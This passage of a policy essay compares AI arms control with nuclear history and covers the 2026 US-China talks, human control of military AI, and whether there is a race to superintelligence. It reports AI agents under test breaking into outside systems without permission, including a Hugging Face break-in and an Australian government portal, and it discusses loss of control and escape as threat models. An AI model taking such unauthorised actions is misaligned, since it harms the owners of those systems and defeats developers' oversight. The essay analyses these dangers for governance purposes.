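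Inspectors would also have to see enough to detect cheating without learning too much, the same conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in nuclear arms control. Vaynman and Volpe think this conflict is worse for AI, because military and civilian systems are so alike and so widespread that thorough inspection would expose both military and economic secrets. They propose that military AI carry identifying marks or run on separate hardware, so that inspectors could tell it apart from civilian AI. That might help with weapons, but it would do little about loss of control, because a civilian system could escape as easily as a military one.

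AI's rapid change also makes negotiation harder. The talks that led to START I lasted nine years, and the missiles remained much the same kind of weapon throughout. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may change substantially during negotiations. They suggest that it may be too early for arms control and that governments could start with confidence-building measures, such as more openness about military AI research. These measures are easier to agree on because nobody has to give anything up, but for the same reason they would not stop a race.

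Matthijs Maas draws more hopeful lessons from nuclear history in *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). He argues that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help achieve arms control. He also expects many military AI systems to have accidents that human supervision will not prevent. Eoin McNamara likewise hopes that governments can stigmatise unsafe AI as they did nuclear weapons, although he notes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists did. Norms can influence developers that inspectors cannot monitor, but they are a weak safeguard if a single violation could be catastrophic.

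Rivals can cooperate in some ways without inspections. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and his colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share methods for controlling AI, since none benefits if a rival loses control. But a method that makes AI more reliable may also tempt states to deploy more powerful systems, as in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

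### The differences compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence for the direction given, not the size of the effect.

| Difference from nuclear weapons | Effect on restraint | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control could harm the builder first | More, if leaders believe in the danger | Moderately: the reasoning is sound, but nobody can calculate the risk |
| No calculation can settle the danger, as one did for atmospheric ignition | Less, because developers can choose a reassuring estimate | Moderately |
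| The winner might dominate its rivals | Less, while leaders believe it | Poorly for dominance itself; better for the effect of believing in it |
| Rivals might sabotage a bid for superintelligence | More, but with a higher risk of war | Poorly: the threat is untested and depends on shared beliefs |
| AI has large civilian benefits | Less, though a narrow ban would cost less | Well |
| Private companies lead development | Probably less, though governments can regulate them | Well for who builds it; moderately for the effect |
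| Inspectors could monitor chips and data centres | About the same, for as long as advanced AI needs many chips | Moderately |
| Weights and algorithms are easy to copy or hide | Less | Well |
| AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate | Less | Moderately |
| Countries gain by sharing ways to control AI | More | Moderately: the nuclear precedent is good, but safer AI may encourage deployment |

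## Whether the United States and China see the same danger in AI

The argument from nuclear history starts with two governments that knew a war could ruin them both. For AI the nearest equivalent is loss of control, because a system that escaped its developers could harm the country that built it as badly as any other. American and Chinese officials both say that AI is dangerous, but they may mean that their rival will get ahead, that criminals or terrorists will misuse the technology, or that people will lose control of it. A government afraid of falling behind will build faster, one afraid of misuse will want rules about who can use the most capable systems, and one afraid of losing control has a reason not to build those systems at all.

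### American positions

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and repeated that whoever wins AI wins, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Much of the alarm that month came from the AI industry. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for developers to slow down, and employees made a similar appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

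Republican leaders in Congress also put competition first. When Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that members could pass AI safeguards, he answered that rushing would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Neither man quite denied the danger. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the US government considers AI risky but is mainly concerned with technological competition when it thinks about China.

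The administration did accept some safeguards. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

By November Trump sounded a little more cautious. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which he did not specify. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject rules that destroyed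 trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

The Americans who speak most plainly about loss of control work outside the administration. Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the MAIM proposal for deterring AI projects by sabotage. In an essay on 22 November, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

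### Chinese positions

Xi Jinping has publicly acknowledged the danger that Trump dismissed. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said countries had to work together to keep it under human control. Yi Zeng, the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, went further, writing that the "hidden danger of human extinction" was growing by the day.

Xi gave up little by issuing his warnings, because they did not include an offer to limit Chinese development. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, he also said that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and that development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". To remedy the unequal access, he wants more AI in more countries.

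Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that Chinese leaders judge the risks of AI partly by how it could affect the security of the regime and the Communist Party. They might therefore want to control what AI systems tell citizens as well as what the systems do.

The Chinese government has rejected calls to slow AI development. Leia Wang says the government sees these calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it some grounds for that view when he said the United States and its partners should "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" to give themselves room to slow down. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI.

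Amodei's position makes sense if China would use an American pause to overtake the United States. But it means asking China to accept second place in exchange for safety. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan and to President Johnson's missile freeze for a similar reason.

| Speaker | Losing to the rival | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Main concern | Unspecified "bad elements" | Dismissed in September |
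| Johnson and Cruz | Main concern | – | – |
| Amodei | Wants democracies to keep their lead | – | Wants development to slow down |
| Alexandr Wang and Ansari | – | – | Main concern |
| Xi | Objects to development by one country alone | Wants joint prevention | Names it directly |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | – | – | Objects to "narratives of threat" |
| Yi Zeng | – | – | Main concern, including extinction |

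A dash means that the speaker's quoted remarks do not mention the danger.

In the United States, company leaders and opposition politicians have warned about losing control of AI, while President Trump has played down the danger. In China, President Xi has issued the warning himself. This is a real difference, but public statements are an uncertain guide to what leaders believe. Stalin scorned the atomic bomb in public while his scientists hurried to build one. Trump may take loss of control more seriously than he admits, and Xi may take it less seriously than he says.

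### The September agreement and its follow-up

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government said they had agreed to a dialogue on it, but the White House did not confirm this. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

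The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the name does not mean the two governments agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese account called the technology AI and added that it "must be kept under human control".

Lonergan argues that the agreement is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's development and has no means of verification or enforcement. She compares it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and reduced the risk of accidental escalation. The 1963 hotline did not limit either side's weapons either, but its purpose was clear. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an AI "incident"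 would include a stolen model, a computer intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the United States and China first had to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, was less specific. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and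 for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

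In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more but is much vaguer. It appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA notes, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation has little control over the decision.

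The understanding also does little about the danger most relevant to the nuclear comparison. Requiring an officer to approve every major attack could prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but it would not stop a civilian system from escaping a company's data centre.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the officials' exchange was due on 27 November. In a commentary for the Chinese news group Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the exchange should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. No public account of the session or its result has come to light, so for now the November follow-up consists of what the leaders said in Shenzhen.

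The two countries continued to compete while they talked. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms could rent. Bessent saw no conflict because he thought the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why both governments could accept it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. Chan also thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

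### The incidents of 2026 as a warning

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing gained access to outside computer systems without permission. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. These incidents made loss of control less hypothetical, although an agent that breaks out of a test is still far from a system that nobody can stop.

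They had the clearest effect on the companies. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* It then shelved a planned release, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had commercial reasons to continue, but it held back, at least for a time, because of what its own systems did.

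The incidents' effect on the two governments is harder to isolate, because the Chinese government had already announced plans for a dialogue in May, before the best-known ones. The incident channel came afterwards and is more likely to be a response to them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government responsible would have no clear way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. A channel could help with that even if the two governments disagreed about every longer-term danger.

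American policy changed much less. Johnson resisted hurried legislation, and in late November Ansari was still asking how many more warnings Congress needed. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement in military AI have not passed.

Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" because attackers were using them for hacking, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. In the nuclear age, the danger of the weapons likewise became a reason to have more of them. His argument also places the danger in the rival's technology, though the agents that broke out of their tests that summer were American. In Tan's model of an AI race, a warning disaster can similarly speed up deployment if each side trusts its own safety work more than the other's.

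The incidents have so far been a weaker warning than the Cuban missile crisis, largely because the leaders had less reason to feel threatened. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same disaster in the same week, and each could see that the other was frightened. In 2026 the agents belonged to American companies and the best-known victims were outside China, so Xi could treat the episode as someone else's accident and Trump could leave much of the response to the companies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who studies the Chinese military, told VOA he expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

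It is also too early to say that the warning has failed. The US-Soviet hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the same interval would give the United States and China until about March 2027 to make the incident channel work.

### Whether there is a race to superintelligence

Some researchers doubt that China is in the race that American politicians describe. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and advise the United States not to provoke it into racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, also disputes that the race is two-sided.

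There is plenty of evidence that American officials see AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion essay, argues that executives and officials use the Chinese threat to sell an unpopular build-out of data centres. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed having data centres in their area. The poll shows why a company might want to invoke a Chinese threat, but not whether that threat is real.

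People who believe in the race can point to China's latest five-year plan, which, as Lonergan notes, makes AI central to a drive for the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Lonergan also treats fierce competition over AI as part of the wider rivalry between the two countries. Liao says the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is good evidence that China wants to be a leading power in AI, but much weaker evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence, because a country can seek better factories, weapons and software without trying to build a system that surpasses people at nearly everything.

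China's chip purchases are further but ambiguous evidence. Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own supply. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest within a few years would probably buy all the chips it could get. But a government preparing for a longer one might prefer chips that Washington could not cut off. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making them, so if China is not racing towards superintelligence, that may reflect what it can do now more than what it wants.

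If he is right about the chips, his case for haste is weaker, because a lead of many years would give the United States time to slow down and test its systems more thoroughly.

The best reply to the no-race view is that American AI could be dangerous whatever China intends. Germany did not race for the atomic bomb, but the United States built one anyway, and the Soviet Union copied it. American companies could lose control of an AI system even if no one in China was trying to build one. And if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was close to a decisive advantage, they might start the race that American officials believe is already under way.

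The view that there is no race changes what a solution would require. If each government would race only out of fear of the other, reassurance might be enough. If only the United States is racing, it could slow down without a treaty and lose less than its politicians suppose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. Neither country would have to verify what the other is doing, but the approach depends on each government fearing its own AI as well as its rival's.

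### A danger that experts still dispute

After Hiroshima, leaders disagreed about what the atomic bomb meant for diplomacy and war, but nobody could reasonably doubt that it could destroy a city. No comparable event has demonstrated the danger of losing control of AI. Experts also disagree about when AI will be powerful enough to make that danger urgent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect general human-level AI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement and production, and they dispute whether AI that improves AI would rapidly become far more capable.

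Loss of control over AI is more like nuclear winter in 1983 than the bomb in 1945, because it is a disaster nobody has seen, predicted from incomplete theory. A president can therefore find qualified people to support either building AI or stopping.

American and Soviet leaders each learned the danger of nuclear war, then learned that the other side knew it too, and eventually relied on that knowledge to a limited extent. Washington and Beijing may have reached the second stage on military AI, since each has told the other that people should remain in charge. They have not reached it on the danger of losing control of AI. Xi has warned of this danger, but Trump has publicly rejected such warnings, and Chinese officials suspect that American calls for restraint are a way to stay ahead. The first premise of the nuclear argument therefore does not yet hold for the danger most likely to give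 both countries a reason to stop.

A serious accident could settle the dispute, as the first atomic test settled whether the bomb would work. That test took place in a desert and left governments time to decide what to do about the bomb, but a convincing demonstration that people cannot control a superintelligent system might happen too late for governments to respond.
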